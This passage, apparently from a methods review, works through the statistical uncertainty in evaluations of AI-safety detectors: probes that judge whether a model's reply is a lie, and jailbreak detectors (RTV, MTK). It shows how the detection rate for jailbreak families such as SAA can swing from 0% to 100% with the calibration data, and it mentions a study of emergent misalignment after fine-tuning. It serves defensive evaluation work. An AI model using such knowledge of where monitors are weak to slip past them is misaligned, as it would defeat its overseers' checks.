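RTV has no random training step. For detectors that have one, a researcher can measure the variation from both the data and the training by repeating the training on each random draw of the data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, did this for small neural-network probes that judge whether a language model's reply is a lie. They trained probes for four open models, with eight levels of access to the model's internals, five probe sizes, and between 100 and 3,000 labelled transcripts. For each of the 1,120 combinations, they drew the data at random eight times and trained eight probes on each draw. The probes trained on the same draw differed only in their optimization seed, which sets the initial weights and the units that training randomly switches off.

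To isolate the effect of the data, they averaged the AUROC of the eight probes within each draw and took the SD of the eight averages. The median of this SD over all combinations was 0.0071, compared with 0.0081 for the SD across optimization seeds. The random start of training therefore mattered about as much as the choice of data.

An auditor who draws data once and trains once is exposed to both. Averaging over eight seeds leaves a little optimization noise in the 0.0071, and subtracting it gives about 0.0065 for the data. The SD of a single run is then √(0.0065² + 0.0081²), or roughly 0.010. (The calculation is approximate because the two medians need not come from the same combination.)

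In the nested design, the eight probes trained on the same transcripts share any sampling error in that draw, so the 64 runs are not independent. Training eight more probes on those transcripts would not reveal the error. Goyal and colleagues therefore base their confidence interval on the eight draw averages, with a standard error of s/√8. For the median SD, the 95% interval is about ±0.006. Treating all 64 runs as independent would make the interval 2.1 times too narrow at the median.

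Their data SD isn't quite a split SD, because each draw also changes the test statements, which adds variation. Overlap between draws reduces variation. Each draw assigns 70% of the same 482 true-or-false statements to training, so two draws share about 70% of their training statements. At 3,000 transcripts, where every draw includes all of its training statements, the data SD is often only 0.002 or 0.003 for probes that read hidden layers, probably in part because the draws reuse the same statements.

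The paper's contour plots instead show the best test-set result from the 64 runs. For 2,000-parameter probes that read only Mistral's replies and were trained on 3,000 transcripts, the mean AUROC was 0.777 and the best was 0.806. The maximum shows what is achievable, but an auditor with one run should expect an AUROC nearer the mean.

Some combinations were much less stable than the median. The worst was a probe with 100 transcripts, access to one of Qwen's hidden layers, and layers of its own only three neurons wide. Its AUROC had an SD of 0.131 across optimization seeds. With 3,000 transcripts, probes of that size and access had an SD of 0.029, and the largest probes had an SD of 0.004. Much of this variation is avoidable, because logistic regression can use the same inputs and has no random start. Goyal and colleagues found that, with 3,000 transcripts, it did as well as their best neural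 probes in almost every case.

### Stability at one calibration size

The dependence on the amount of data applies to RTV too. Its five splits all had 100 prompts per class. For a statistic that behaves like an average, the SD grows as 1/√n when the calibration set shrinks, so 25 prompts per class would roughly double it. That rule fails once a component of the detector breaks down. Derya and Sunar also built RTV from smaller calibration sets, with one result for each size:

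| Prompts per class | Threshold | Attack prompts detected (of 164) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 11.03 | 130 (79.3%) |
| 20 | 5.19 | 164 (100%) |
| 30 | 4.80 | 159 (97.0%) |
| 50 | 4.49 | 164 (100%) |
| 100 | 4.71 | 164 (100%) |

With only ten prompts for 15 features, the sample covariance has no inverse, so the distances depend heavily on the shrinkage formula, and the threshold more than doubles. The result at 30 prompts is more puzzling, because that detector missed five attacks that the detector with 20 prompts caught. The most likely explanation is an unlucky draw. If so, the detection rate at 30 prompts can fall by three points from one calibration set to another, far more than the ± 0.2 points at 100. An operator who has only 30 prompts per class would need to run the splits at that size to measure the spread.

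## How much AUROC depends on the fixed test set

Derya and Sunar scored all five of their random-split detectors on the same 164 attack prompts and 200 ordinary ones. If the two groups happened to be easy to tell apart, all five AUROCs would be too high, and the split SD of 0.003 would not reflect this. Estimating how far the AUROC might move on another test set requires a separate calculation from the existing test scores, but no further splits.

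### Four parts of a measured AUROC

Imagine repeating the whole experiment with many calibration sets and many test sets, all drawn from the same sources. The AUROC of the detector from split k on the one test set at hand is then

aₖ = μ + cₖ + t + iₖ

- μ is the average AUROC over all calibration sets and all test sets.
- cₖ is the calibration effect, or how much better than μ detector k does when averaged over all test sets.
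- t is the test-set effect, or how much easier this test set is than usual for the detectors the recipe produces.
- iₖ is the interaction. It is whatever remains, and it is positive when this test set happens to suit detector k in particular.

Some invented figures for two splits and two test sets:

| | Test set A | Test set B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Split 1 | 0.990 | 0.984 | 0.987 |
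| Split 2 | 0.996 | 0.982 | 0.989 |
| Average | 0.993 | 0.983 | 0.988 |

Split 2 is 0.001 better than average and test set A is 0.005 easier than average, which together predict an AUROC of 0.994. The actual figure is 0.996, so the interaction is 0.002. A researcher who has only test set A would report a mean of 0.993, which is 0.005 too high, and could not detect the error from the two values 0.990 and 0.996.

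The mean over K splits on one test set is

ā = μ + t + (1/K) · Σₖ (cₖ + iₖ)

The test-set effect t survives in full, because it is the same number in all K results. If the splits are independent of one another and of the test set, the effects are uncorrelated and their variances add:

Var(ā) = σ²(test) + [σ²(cal) + σ²(int)] / K

More splits shrink the second term towards zero and leave the first untouched. The split SD cannot reveal the first term either, since it depends only on differences between splits, and t cancels from those:

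a₁ − a₂ = (c₁ − c₂) + (i₁ − i₂)

The squared split SD therefore estimates σ²(cal) + σ²(int), which is a little larger than the calibration variance alone. The interaction term arises because two detectors that are equally good overall will still get different AUROCs on 364 prompts, since they put different pairs in the wrong order. A larger test set reduces this term.

Statisticians in medical imaging worked this out for AUROC some time ago. Yousef, Wagner and Loew (2006), in *Assessing Classifiers from Two Independent Data Sets Using ROC Analysis*, distinguish the AUROC of one trained classifier from the mean and variance of AUROC over training sets. They also derive a closed-form variance for the estimate, with several components. Gallas, Yousef and Chen (2012), in *Classifier variability*, extended the theory, which covers the case where the test set is kept apart and used only once. Yousef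 (2019), in *AUC*, points out that regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration may require this.

Chen and Gallas (2010) compare training sets to the readers in a radiology study and test sets to the cases. In such a study, several radiologists read the same scans so that researchers can estimate how well radiologists do in general. Adding radiologists averages out differences in individual skill, but if the scans are unusually clear, everyone's score will still be too high.

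### The Hanley–McNeil formula

The test-set standard error is the amount by which the AUROC of one fixed detector would vary over new test sets of the same size. AUROC is an average over pairs of one attack prompt and one ordinary prompt, and RTV's test set has 32,800 such pairs. If the pairs were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9946 × 0.0054 / 32,800), or 0.0004. But they are far from independent, because each attack prompt appears in 200 pairs and each ordinary prompt in 164. A single attack prompt with a very low score can therefore put up to 200 pairs in the wrong order.

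The exact variance takes the sharing into account. For n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, *Tree-based methods for estimating heterogeneous model performance and model combining* (2025) gives it as

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊n₋)

where A is the AUROC, Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. *The Fermi–Dirac distribution provides a calibrated probabilistic output for binary classifiers* has the same formula and recommends a confidence interval with every reported AUROC.

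Papers rarely publish Q₁ and Q₂. Hanley and McNeil (1982) got round this by supposing that the scores in each class follow an exponential distribution, in which case

Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A)

A reader then needs only the AUROC and the two sample sizes. For RTV, with A = 0.9946, n₊ = 164 and n₋ = 200, Q₁ − A² is 0.000029 and Q₂ − A² is 0.002678, so

SE² = (0.0054 + 0.0047 + 0.5330) / 32,800 = 0.0000166

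and the standard error is 0.0041. That is ten times the figure for independent pairs, and larger than the split SD. By this estimate, the choice of test prompts left more uncertainty in RTV's AUROC than the choice of calibration prompts did.

### DeLong's method

A researcher who has the test scores can drop the exponential assumption. DeLong and colleagues (1988) start from two sets of proportions. For each positive i, Vᵢ is the share of negatives that score lower. For each negative j, Wⱼ is the share of positives that score higher. Ties count as half, and both sets average to the AUROC. The variance, as *Identification of Separable OTUs for Multinomial Classification in Compositional Data Analysis* (2025) writes it out, is

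SE² = Σᵢ (Vᵢ − A)² / [n₊(n₊ − 1)] + Σⱼ (Wⱼ − A)² / [n₋(n₋ − 1)]

The small test set with harmful scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and harmless scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 has an AUROC of 11/12, or 0.92. The harmful examples have V = 1, 1 and 3/4, and the harmless ones have W = 2/3, 1, 1 and 1. The two variance terms are each 0.0069, so the standard error is √0.0139, or 0.12. An AUROC estimated from these seven examples is therefore very imprecise.

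Derya and Sunar did not publish RTV's scores, but their detection rates indicate where the errors are. In the Hanley–McNeil calculation, 98% of the variance comes from the last term. That term is large because the calculation assumes exponentially distributed scores, which include a few positives very close to zero. Under this assumption, nearly all the errors come from a handful of attack prompts that score like ordinary ones. RTV's errors seem to come instead from a few ordinary prompts that score like attacks. It caught all 164 attack prompts at 5% FPR. If that FPR refers to the test set, every attack prompt scored above at least 190 of the 200 ordinary ones. An AUROC of 0.9946 means about 177 misordered pairs, and all of them must then involve the ten highest-scoring ordinary prompts.

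Many arrangements fit these figures. Two of them are:

| Ordinary prompts that outscore attack prompts | Misordered pairs | DeLong standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three outscore 31 attack prompts each, seven outscore 12 each | 177 | 0.0021 |
| One outscores 115 attack prompts, two outscore 31 each | 177 | 0.0038 |

Both arrangements reproduce the published detection rates, with no attack prompt missed at 5% FPR and 31 missed at 1%. The Hanley–McNeil value of 0.0041 is thus probably too high for RTV, perhaps by a factor of two. Whether the test-set error exceeds the split SD of 0.003 depends on which ordinary prompts scored high, which can't be determined without the scores.

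The ordinary prompts account for 76% of the variance in the first arrangement and 99% in the second. If either arrangement is close to the truth, the best way to estimate RTV's AUROC more precisely is to test more ordinary prompts.

### The bootstrap over test examples

The bootstrap simulates new test sets by resampling the existing one. For RTV, a researcher would draw 164 attack prompts from the original 164 with replacement, so some would appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher would then draw 200 ordinary prompts the same way, recompute the AUROC from the stored scores, and repeat the process. The standard deviation of these AUROCs is the standard error. The detector stays the same throughout, so the bootstrap, like the two formulas, leaves out the effect of calibration.

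Up to 200 bootstrap resamples are usually enough to estimate a standard error, according to Yousef, though estimating the uncertainty in a classifier's performance can take thousands. Wu, Martin and Kacker, in *Validation of Nonparametric Two-sample Bootstrap in ROC Analysis on Large Datasets*, tested the bootstrap on AUROC because AUROC has an analytical standard error to compare against. The bootstrap is more useful for metrics that have no such formula.

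Resampling can also account for test examples that come in groups, by drawing whole groups instead of single examples. If a test set contains ten rewordings of one request, a detector that misses one will probably miss the others, so the ten provide much less information than ten separate requests.

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) fine-tuned a language model on narrow bad advice and measured how often it then gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The rate was 27.7% over 2,100 answers, but those answers came from only 83 groups of prompts and three training seeds. Nadaf treats the prompt group as the unit of analysis and reports a 95% interval of 21.3% to 34.6%. Treating the 2,100 answers as independent would have given an interval of about 25.8% to 29.6%, less than a third as wide.

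That study tests every training seed on the same prompts, just as a repeated-split test scores the same test examples under every calibration split. Resampling only the prompts gives an interval for the models already trained. An interval for the next fine-tuned model must also include the variation between training runs, and three seeds are very few for estimating that variation.

When the test set has no misordered pairs, every resample has an AUROC of exactly 1, and the bootstrap, DeLong's formula and the Hanley–McNeil formula all give a standard error of zero. The test set is then too small or too easy for any method to estimate the uncertainty in AUROC.

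### Adding the two errors for RTV

Putting the Hanley–McNeil standard error and the split SD into the variance formula gives an estimate of how precisely RTV's results fix μ, the long-run average of the recipe:

| AUROC reported from | Calculation | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One split | √(0.0041² + 0.003²) | 0.0051 |
| Mean of five splits | √(0.0041² + 0.003²/5) | 0.0043 |
| Mean of unlimited splits | √(0.0041²) | 0.0041 |

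The standard error in the table is 0.0043, more than three times the earlier figure of 0.0013, which leaves out the test set. Using five splits instead of one lowers the standard error by about 15%, and adding more splits would lower it by at most another 5%. A test set four times as large, with the same five splits, would lower it to about 0.0024.

These sums count the interaction twice. The Hanley–McNeil formula describes one fixed detector, whose result varies with both t and its own iₖ, so the squared standard error estimates σ²(test) + σ²(int). The squared split SD also includes σ²(int). The values in the table are for zero interaction. If the whole split SD is interaction, the three standard errors are 0.0041, 0.0031 and 0.0027. The true values lie between these two extremes, provided the two inputs are reliable.

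Saved test scores make it possible to separate the parts. The researcher averages each example's V or W over the K detectors and applies DeLong's formula to the averages. The result estimates

D(mean) = σ²(test) + σ²(int)/K

Applying the formula to each detector separately and averaging the K variances estimates

D(single) = σ²(test) + σ²(int)

The difference between them, multiplied by K/(K − 1), is the interaction variance. Subtracting that from the squared split SD gives the calibration variance, but with five splits this estimate will be rough and can be negative.

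An interval of 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.9946 runs from 0.987 to 1.003, past the ceiling again. A common repair is to build the interval on the log-odds scale, ln(A/(1 − A)), where there is no ceiling, and convert back:

- the log-odds of 0.9946 are 5.22
- the standard error on that scale is 0.0041/(0.9946 × 0.0054), or about 0.76
- the interval from 3.73 to 6.70 converts back to 0.977 to 0.999

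By this calculation, the share of misordered pairs, estimated at 0.5%, could be anywhere from 0.1% to 2.3%. Both intervals cover only the original detector's test-set error and rely on the exponential assumption.

### Freezing the test set or reshuffling it

If the test set contributes so much of the error, a researcher might redraw it along with the calibration set. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau, 2026) divides the error from a finite test set into two parts. One part depends on which examples are in the test set and is shared by every model trained on a given split. The other depends on which of those examples a particular model gets wrong, so it is specific to each training run. Researchers often retrain neural networks several times on a frozen split and average the scores, which divides the run-specific part by the number of runs but leaves the shared part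 unchanged. Only drawing new test examples reduces the shared part.

Eve and colleagues measured the benefit of reshuffling as a "sample gain", the factor by which a single test set would have to grow to give an equally precise result. Calculating the gain requires knowing each model's true performance, so they held back a very large benchmarking set, 100,000 examples in the simulations. Each split put 20% of the remaining data into the test set. On simulated data, the gain for ridge regression, a stable linear method, was 4.1 after 20 splits and 4.8 after 200. After 200 splits, it was about 10 for a small neural network and 15 for a regression on randomly drawn features. On real tissue scans and customer reviews, gains reached about 11 after 20 splits.

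An approximation in the paper explains the pattern:

gain ≈ K / (1 + (K − 1)ω)

Here ω is the share of one test set that also appears in another split's test set, multiplied by the correlation between the two models' errors on those shared examples. A method that makes the same errors on every split has a correlation of 1, so with 20% test sets ω is 0.2. The gain is then 4.2 after 20 splits and cannot exceed 5, the gain from testing on the whole dataset. Methods whose errors change from split to split have a smaller ω and gain more. With a frozen test set the overlap is 100%, so a stable detector has a gain of 1 however many times the researcher refits it.

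Reshuffling has a floor of its own. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, prove an exact formula for the variance of a cross-validated average, with AUROC among the metrics it covers, and split it into two sources. Sampling variance comes from which examples the researcher collected. For a given training size it is the same under every way of splitting, and no number of splits reduces it. Split noise comes from the random assignment of those examples to training and test, and averaging over more splits does reduce it. (Split noise is an error in the average, so it is not the same as the split SD.)

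Independent random splits have more split noise than K-fold cross-validation because chance decides how often each example is tested, while K-fold tests every example equally often. For AUROC, however, ordinary K-fold compares a positive with a negative only if both land in the same fold, so using more folds means comparing fewer pairs. O'Connell and Speiser show that this adds noise, and that a paired version of K-fold, which compares every positive with every negative, removes it.

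The reshuffled results are also correlated because the same examples are used for training in one split and testing in another. Fava (2025) proves in *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits* that averages over such splits still approach a normal distribution under weak conditions. The usual confidence interval therefore works for many purposes, but it can be too narrow for comparing two models.

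With RTV, a researcher can reshuffle only the ordinary prompts between calibration and test. The calibration set contains no attack prompts, so all 164 stay in the test set in every split. If the misordered pairs do come from a few ordinary prompts, reshuffling the ordinary prompts is more useful than reshuffling the attack prompts would be. Refitting RTV takes little computation, so a researcher can run both designs, using a fixed test set to estimate the split SD and a reshuffled one to get a better estimate of the mean.

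### What an error bar should cover

An operator who has fitted a detector and will use it unchanged wants to know how well that detector works. Its calibration effect is then part of what the operator is measuring, so the test-set standard error is the right one. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* notes that some statisticians call the fitted model's performance its "true" performance, because it is what one expects of the model after release.

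Yousef (2019), in *Assessment of multiple-biomarker classifiers*, prefers the average over training sets. He argues that developers keep collecting data and retraining classifiers they describe as frozen, and that performance can then move well outside an interval based on the test set alone. His example is a model of lymphoma survival that its developers trained on 95 biopsies and confirmed on 96 others with p < 0.001. When the statistician Robert Tibshirani swapped the two sets and applied the same procedure, it did not reproduce the model, and he called the result "extremely fragile". A test-set interval could not have revealed this fragility, because it treats the trained model as fixed. Yousef's argument also applies to safety detectors that read activations, because changing the language model usually requires refitting the detector.

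Researchers have often neglected variance from the training set because of a result in Fukunaga's textbook on pattern recognition. Near the best possible classifier, a small error in the fit lowers performance only in proportion to the square of that error. The variance from N training examples therefore falls as 1/N², while the variance from N test examples falls as 1/N, so the test set dominates. Yousef objects that the result assumes normally distributed data and a classifier already close to the optimum, and that the analysis omits an interaction term that depends on both sample sizes. In *A general model for finite-sample effects in training and testing*, Beiden, Maloof and Wagner found that the training sample more commonly dominates when researchers compare classifiers. One reason is that classifiers tested on the same examples share much of the test-set effect, which cancels from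 the difference (paired tests use this). For RTV on its own, the training-set and test-set errors appear to be similar in size, so neither is safe to leave out.

Error bars are harder to interpret when a figure includes different kinds of methods. Kramár and colleagues plot the test error of their Gemini probes against cost, alongside language models prompted to classify the input, and they caution that some of the error bars are wide. A prompted model's result can vary with the test examples, and perhaps with randomness in its answers, but it has no retraining error because it has no fitting data or training seed. A probe's result also depends on which seed its developers keep, so another round of training could produce a different probe. A bar that covers only seed selection can happen to be the same length as one that covers only the test examples, so readers need to know which sources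 of variation each bar includes before they interpret any overlap.

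## Why the detection rate can change when AUROC does not

Deng (2026), in *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection*, tested detectors that look for defects in photographs of manufactured parts. One of them scores a photograph by its distance from stored photographs of sound parts, using the features of an image model called DINOv2. Deng built it three times from different random draws, each with 300 sound images as fitting data and another 150 as threshold data. Over the three builds, the AUROC on one type of photograph varied by about 0.006, but the share of small point defects caught ran from 45.5% to 87.9%. That is the difference between catching 15 and 29 of the same 33 defective images. (The AUROC also covers other kinds of defect.)

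The detection rate depends on a single threshold. A new calibration set can move that threshold, which does not change AUROC, or it can shift some scores across the threshold, which may change AUROC only slightly.

### From threshold data to a false-positive rate

Suppose the score is fixed and the developer sets the threshold at the r-th highest of m harmless scores, so that r of them lie at or above it. For a target FPR of 5% and m = 200, r is 10. The true FPR is the share of all future harmless inputs from the same source that score above this threshold, and it would be exactly 5% only by chance.

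How far off it is likely to be doesn't depend on the detector. For each threshold example, let u be the share of all harmless inputs that score higher than it does. A randomly drawn harmless input is as likely to be in the top 1% as in any other 1%, so u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, provided there are no ties. The r-th highest score has the r-th smallest u, and that u is the true FPR. The r-th smallest of m independent uniform numbers follows a known distribution:

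true FPR ~ Beta(r, m + 1 − r)

In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) derive this distribution for a detector that checks whether an image came from a particular image generator. Its mean is r/(m + 1), and its standard deviation is close to √(α(1 − α)/m), where α is the target FPR. The last two rows of the table are their examples.

| Harmless scores (m) | Target FPR | r | 95% range of the true FPR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
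| 200 | 5% | 10 | 2.4% to 8.4% |
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.12% to 2.75% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 3.7% to 6.4% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.48% to 1.70% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 50 | 0.37% to 0.65% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.05% to 0.17% |

The relative error depends almost entirely on r. In all three rows with r = 10, the true FPR can be anywhere from about half the target to 1.7 times the target. The relative error is therefore about as large for a target of 0.1% with 10,000 images as for a target of 5% with 200 prompts. With 200 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold depends on the second-highest score, and the true FPR can be anywhere from an eighth of the target to nearly three times the target.

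When r is this small, the exact rule for placing the threshold also matters. If two of 200 scores must lie strictly above the threshold, a developer may set it at the third-highest score. The false positive rate then follows a Beta(3, 198) distribution, with a mean of 1.5% and a 95% range of 0.3% to 3.6%. NumPy's default formula for the 99th percentile of 200 scores puts the threshold almost exactly at the third-highest score, so a developer who uses it to aim for 1% will get 1.5% on average.

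Under this law, the 40 to 47 harmless examples in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* give an expected FPR of 2.1% to 2.4% (1/48 to 1/41) instead of the intended 1%. Min and colleagues aimed for an FPR of 10% with 200 examples, which gives a true FPR between 6% and 14% in 95% of cases. Chance could therefore explain the lowest of their averages, 12.5%, but hardly the highest, 15.7%.

A test set of limited size adds its own error. Before Tehabsim and colleagues applied thresholds set on 200 curated prompts to other traffic, they calculated how high the realized FPR could go by chance when the target was 5%, and got a one-sided 95% limit of about 9%. The Beta law gives 7.7% for r = 10. Their limit is higher, probably in part because they measured the realized FPR on 500 test prompts, where the number of false alarms also varies by chance.

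Yao and Juarez note that their ranges hold only if the score is fixed and the source of harmless inputs does not change. The examples used to set the threshold must also be independent of one another and must not have been used for fitting. RTV does not meet this last condition because it uses the same examples for both.

### How many harmless examples a guarantee takes

With the threshold at the tenth-highest of 200 scores, the true FPR is above 5% for 45% of calibration sets. An operator who must keep the FPR below a limit α needs a more cautious threshold, and Deng gives a rule for choosing it. The number of the m calibration scores that fall in the top α of all harmless scores is binomial, with m trials and probability α. The threshold can be the k-th highest score if this number is at least k with a probability of 95% or more.

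For m = 200 and a limit of 5%, k is 5, so the threshold rises from the tenth-highest score to the fifth-highest. The true FPR then stays within 5% for about 97% of calibration sets, but it averages 2.5%, half of what the operator was willing to accept. As a result, the detector misses attacks that a lower threshold would have caught.

The most cautious threshold available is the highest calibration score. It fails only if none of the m examples falls in the top α, which has probability (1 − α)ᵐ. Setting this to at most 5% gives the smallest usable calibration set:

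m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

Limiting the false positive rate to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 harmless examples, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.0485 and 0.95⁵⁸ is 0.051. A limit of 1% takes 299, 0.5% takes 598, and 0.1% takes 2,995. With fewer examples, even a threshold at the highest observed score does not give 95% confidence. Deng had 150 sound images per build, so a threshold at their highest score supports a 1% limit with only 78% confidence. The robot study had 40 harmless examples, and the lowest limit they support with 95% confidence is 7.2%, which is well above 1%.

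These minimums hold for any shape of score distribution. Deng's proof also allows for tied scores, as long as the detector flags only scores strictly above the threshold. The proof does require the examples to be drawn independently from the harmless inputs that the detector will be used on.

In his tests, Deng chose a limit of 10%, for which the rule sets the threshold at the ninth-highest of 150 calibration scores. That should produce an FPR of 9/151, or 6.0%, on average. Over nine combinations of detector and type of photograph, the mean FPR on new sound parts was between 4.8% and 6.8%. On a second dataset, of magnetic tiles, he ran two detectors with three random splits each. Five of the six realized FPRs were between 4.8% and 9.2%, and the sixth was 12.3%. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows about 3% of calibration sets to exceed the limit, but an operator who had drawn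 that calibration set could not have known this from the calibration scores.

### From the false-positive rate to the detection rate

An error in the threshold moves the detector along its ROC curve, which changes the detection rate. If the true FPR is 1 point higher than intended, the detection rate rises by about 1 point times the slope of the curve there. The slope is the density of harmful scores at the threshold divided by the density of harmless ones. Where the slope is 3, for example, a 1-point rise in FPR raises the detection rate by about 3 points.

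Adding the error from a limited number of harmful test examples gives an approximate variance for the measured detection rate:

Var(TPR) ≈ TPR(1 − TPR)/n₊ + slope² × α(1 − α)/m

where n₊ is the number of harmful test examples. The first term is the usual variance of a proportion. The second is the variance of the true FPR, carried over to the detection rate by the slope. The terms add because the threshold examples and the harmful test examples are separate samples. The formula treats the score as fixed, so any effect of refitting comes on top. In a repeated-split test, the harmful test examples stay the same, so only the second term and the effect of refitting contribute to the split SD.

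One can estimate the slope from a test set's ROC curve by dividing the rise in TPR over a small window around α by the window's width. *Design-based causal inference for ROC curves* (2026) also takes the slope from the empirical curve for its confidence intervals. It does this rather than estimate the two densities because the curve depends only on the order of the scores. The window should narrow in proportion to 1/√n as the sample grows. If it is too narrow, the estimate depends on only one or two harmless examples.

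A textbook detector shows the usual size of the two terms. Let the harmless and harmful scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, far enough apart for an AUROC of 0.942, and let the test set hold 500 attacks:

| Target FPR | Detection rate | ROC slope | SD from the 500 attacks | SD from the threshold, m = 200 | SD from the threshold, m = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
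| 5% | 72% | 3.3 | 2.0 points | 5.0 points | 2.3 points |
| 1% | 46% | 15 | 2.2 points | 10.5 points | 4.7 points |

The threshold adds more error to the detection rate than the test attacks do in every case. Lowering the target FPR from 5% to 1% halves the error in the FPR but makes the slope more than four times as steep, so the error in the detection rate doubles. Testing on more attacks does not reduce the error from the threshold; only collecting more harmless threshold data does. Guaranteeing a limit on the FPR also lowers the detection rate. For the same detector, moving the threshold from the tenth-highest of 200 scores to the fifth-highest lowers the average FPR to 2.5% and the detection rate from 72% to about 60%.

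### A steep ROC curve on Llama-2

Real ROC curves can be far steeper than this. Tehabsim and colleagues ran MTK on Llama-2 with a threshold set on about 1,000 prompts from real users, aiming for an FPR of 5%. For one family of jailbreaks, called SAA, the AUROC was 0.942. The normal distributions above would give a detection rate of 73% at the realized FPR of 5.4%, but MTK detected 11.4%. At an FPR of 7.6%, it detected all of them. The average slope between these two points is

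(1.000 − 0.114) / (0.076 − 0.054) ≈ 40

Each class had 500 test prompts, so the slope comes from the 443 SAA prompts and 11 harmless prompts that scored between the two thresholds. The slope is uncertain because it depends on so few harmless prompts. The binomial limits for 11 out of 500 allow a slope anywhere from about 23 to 80.

With m = 1,000, the true FPR has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, which at a slope of 40 corresponds to 28 points of detection rate. The first term of the variance formula, for 500 test attacks, gives 1.4 points. The straight-line approximation is crude because the detection rate must stay between 0% and 100% and the slope changes quickly. Reading the detection rates off the curve over the 95% range of the true FPR, 3.7% to 6.4%, is safer. At the lower end, MTK would catch at most 11% of the SAA prompts, and the upper end lies in the middle of the steep part.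 A different sample of 1,000 harmless prompts could easily have produced a published figure of 5% or 50%.

The SAA prompts have similar scores because they are so alike. The released ones share one underlying request and differ mainly in their endings. When Tehabsim and colleagues made 850 versions with different requests in the same format, MTK detected 11.2% of them, so the format alone seems to be enough to keep the scores close. Prompts with nearly equal scores cross a threshold together. The 500 prompts are also not independent tests of the detector, so the 1.4-point figure above is too low.

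A low detection rate does not always have this cause. On Llama-3, MTK detected 0.2% of SAA prompts, which Tehabsim and colleagues describe as a stable miss. The Llama-2 figure, in contrast, is sensitive to which harmless prompts happened to set the threshold. Readers can distinguish the two cases from the ROC curve near the operating point, but not from a single table entry.

A jump of this kind hardly changes AUROC. If a refit raised the scores of those 443 prompts just enough to pass the eleven harmless ones, the detection rate would go from 11.4% to 100%. The refit would correct the order of at most 443 × 11 of the 250,000 pairs of attack and harmless prompts, so the AUROC for SAA would rise by at most 0.02. The average AUROC over twelve jailbreak families would rise by less than 0.002.

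### MTK and the redrawn reference bank

MTK's score is unusually easy to trace back to its fitting data. The detector stores a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, it sorts the bank at each layer of the model by distance from the new prompt's activations. It then finds the k nearest harmless prompts and counts how many harmful ones come before each of them. If mⱼ is the count for the j-th nearest harmless prompt, the feature at layer l is

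r_l = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) · Σⱼ mⱼ

The feature is the average position of the k nearest harmless prompts in the sorted list. Suppose k is 3 and the five nearest entries are harmless, harmful, harmful, harmless and harmless. The harmless ones are in positions 1, 4 and 5, which average 3.33. The formula gives the same result, 2 + (0 + 2 + 2)/3. If no harmful prompts came between them, the feature would have its minimum of 2.

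The features from successive layers form a trajectory, and an isolation forest scores how unusual it is by repeatedly cutting up the data at random and counting the cuts needed to separate that trajectory from the rest. Fewer cuts mean a more unusual trajectory, whether its values are unusually high or unusually low. On Llama-2, Llama-3 and Vicuna, fewer harmful prompts came ahead of the nearest harmless neighbours for SAA prompts than for ordinary harmless prompts. On Mistral, more did, and Tehabsim and colleagues link this to the better detection on that model.

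The feature depends only on the order of the bank's prompts, so replacing some of them can change the feature even when the new prompt and the language model stay the same. MTK's published code uses one random seed to draw the bank, choose the attack prompts for testing and grow the forest. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the whole procedure with 50 seeds. On Mistral, the detection rate for SAA at a target FPR of 5% ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 30.3%, while the AUROC over all families changed relatively little. When they redrew only the bank and kept the test prompts and the forest's random choices fixed, the detection rate still ranged from 0% to 100%.

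The SAA scores on Mistral help explain how the detection rate can change much more than AUROC. With the seed in the published code, MTK detected 0.2% of SAA prompts at a realized FPR of 0.6% and all of them at 4.8%. On a test set of 500 harmless prompts, those rates correspond to 3 and 24 false alarms, so nearly all the SAA prompts scored within a range that contained 21 harmless prompts, just above the 5% threshold. A redrawn bank that lowered the SAA scores past about two dozen harmless prompts could reduce the detection rate from 100% to zero while lowering the SAA family's AUROC by only about 0.04.

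The published seed gives a detection rate of 100% on Mistral, so anyone who read only that run would have seen a good result. The published seeds ranked second of the 50 runs by average AUROC for Llama-2 and first for each of the other three models. The paper does not speculate about how those seeds were chosen. A single published run of MTK is weak evidence of what another bank would give. In every draw that Tehabsim and colleagues evaluated, at least one family with 50 or more test prompts had a detection rate below 20%.

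Part of the change in ranking on Llama-2 can be traced to three formatting errors in the pool of harmful prompts, which often ranked close to SAA prompts. The AUROC for SAA tended to be higher when a draw included more of these entries (the rank correlation over 50 draws was 0.83). Three entries can have this effect in a bank of 1,600 because the feature depends only on the nearest neighbours. In a detector based on class averages, each would have contributed 1/800 of one average. The three entries mainly affected ranking and did not explain the low detection rate at 5%.

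Tehabsim and colleagues caution that the variation from one bank to another does not consistently exceed the uncertainty from sampling test prompts. They take the redraws as evidence that the bank matters, but not that it is always the largest source of variance. Sampling test prompts cannot explain the range for SAA on Mistral, because every bank-only redraw used the same test prompts. The caveat matters more for the smaller families. One of the twelve has 19 test prompts, so a single prompt changes its detection rate by about five points.

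Milder versions of the same pattern appear in other detectors. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* reports means and standard deviations over five random seeds, though not over calibration splits:

| Detector and model | AUROC | TPR at 5% FPR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gaussian mixture, Qwen 1.5B | 0.780 ± 0.005 | 0.343 ± 0.039 |
| One-class SVM, Gemma 4 26B | 0.886 ± 0.003 | 0.512 ± 0.031 |
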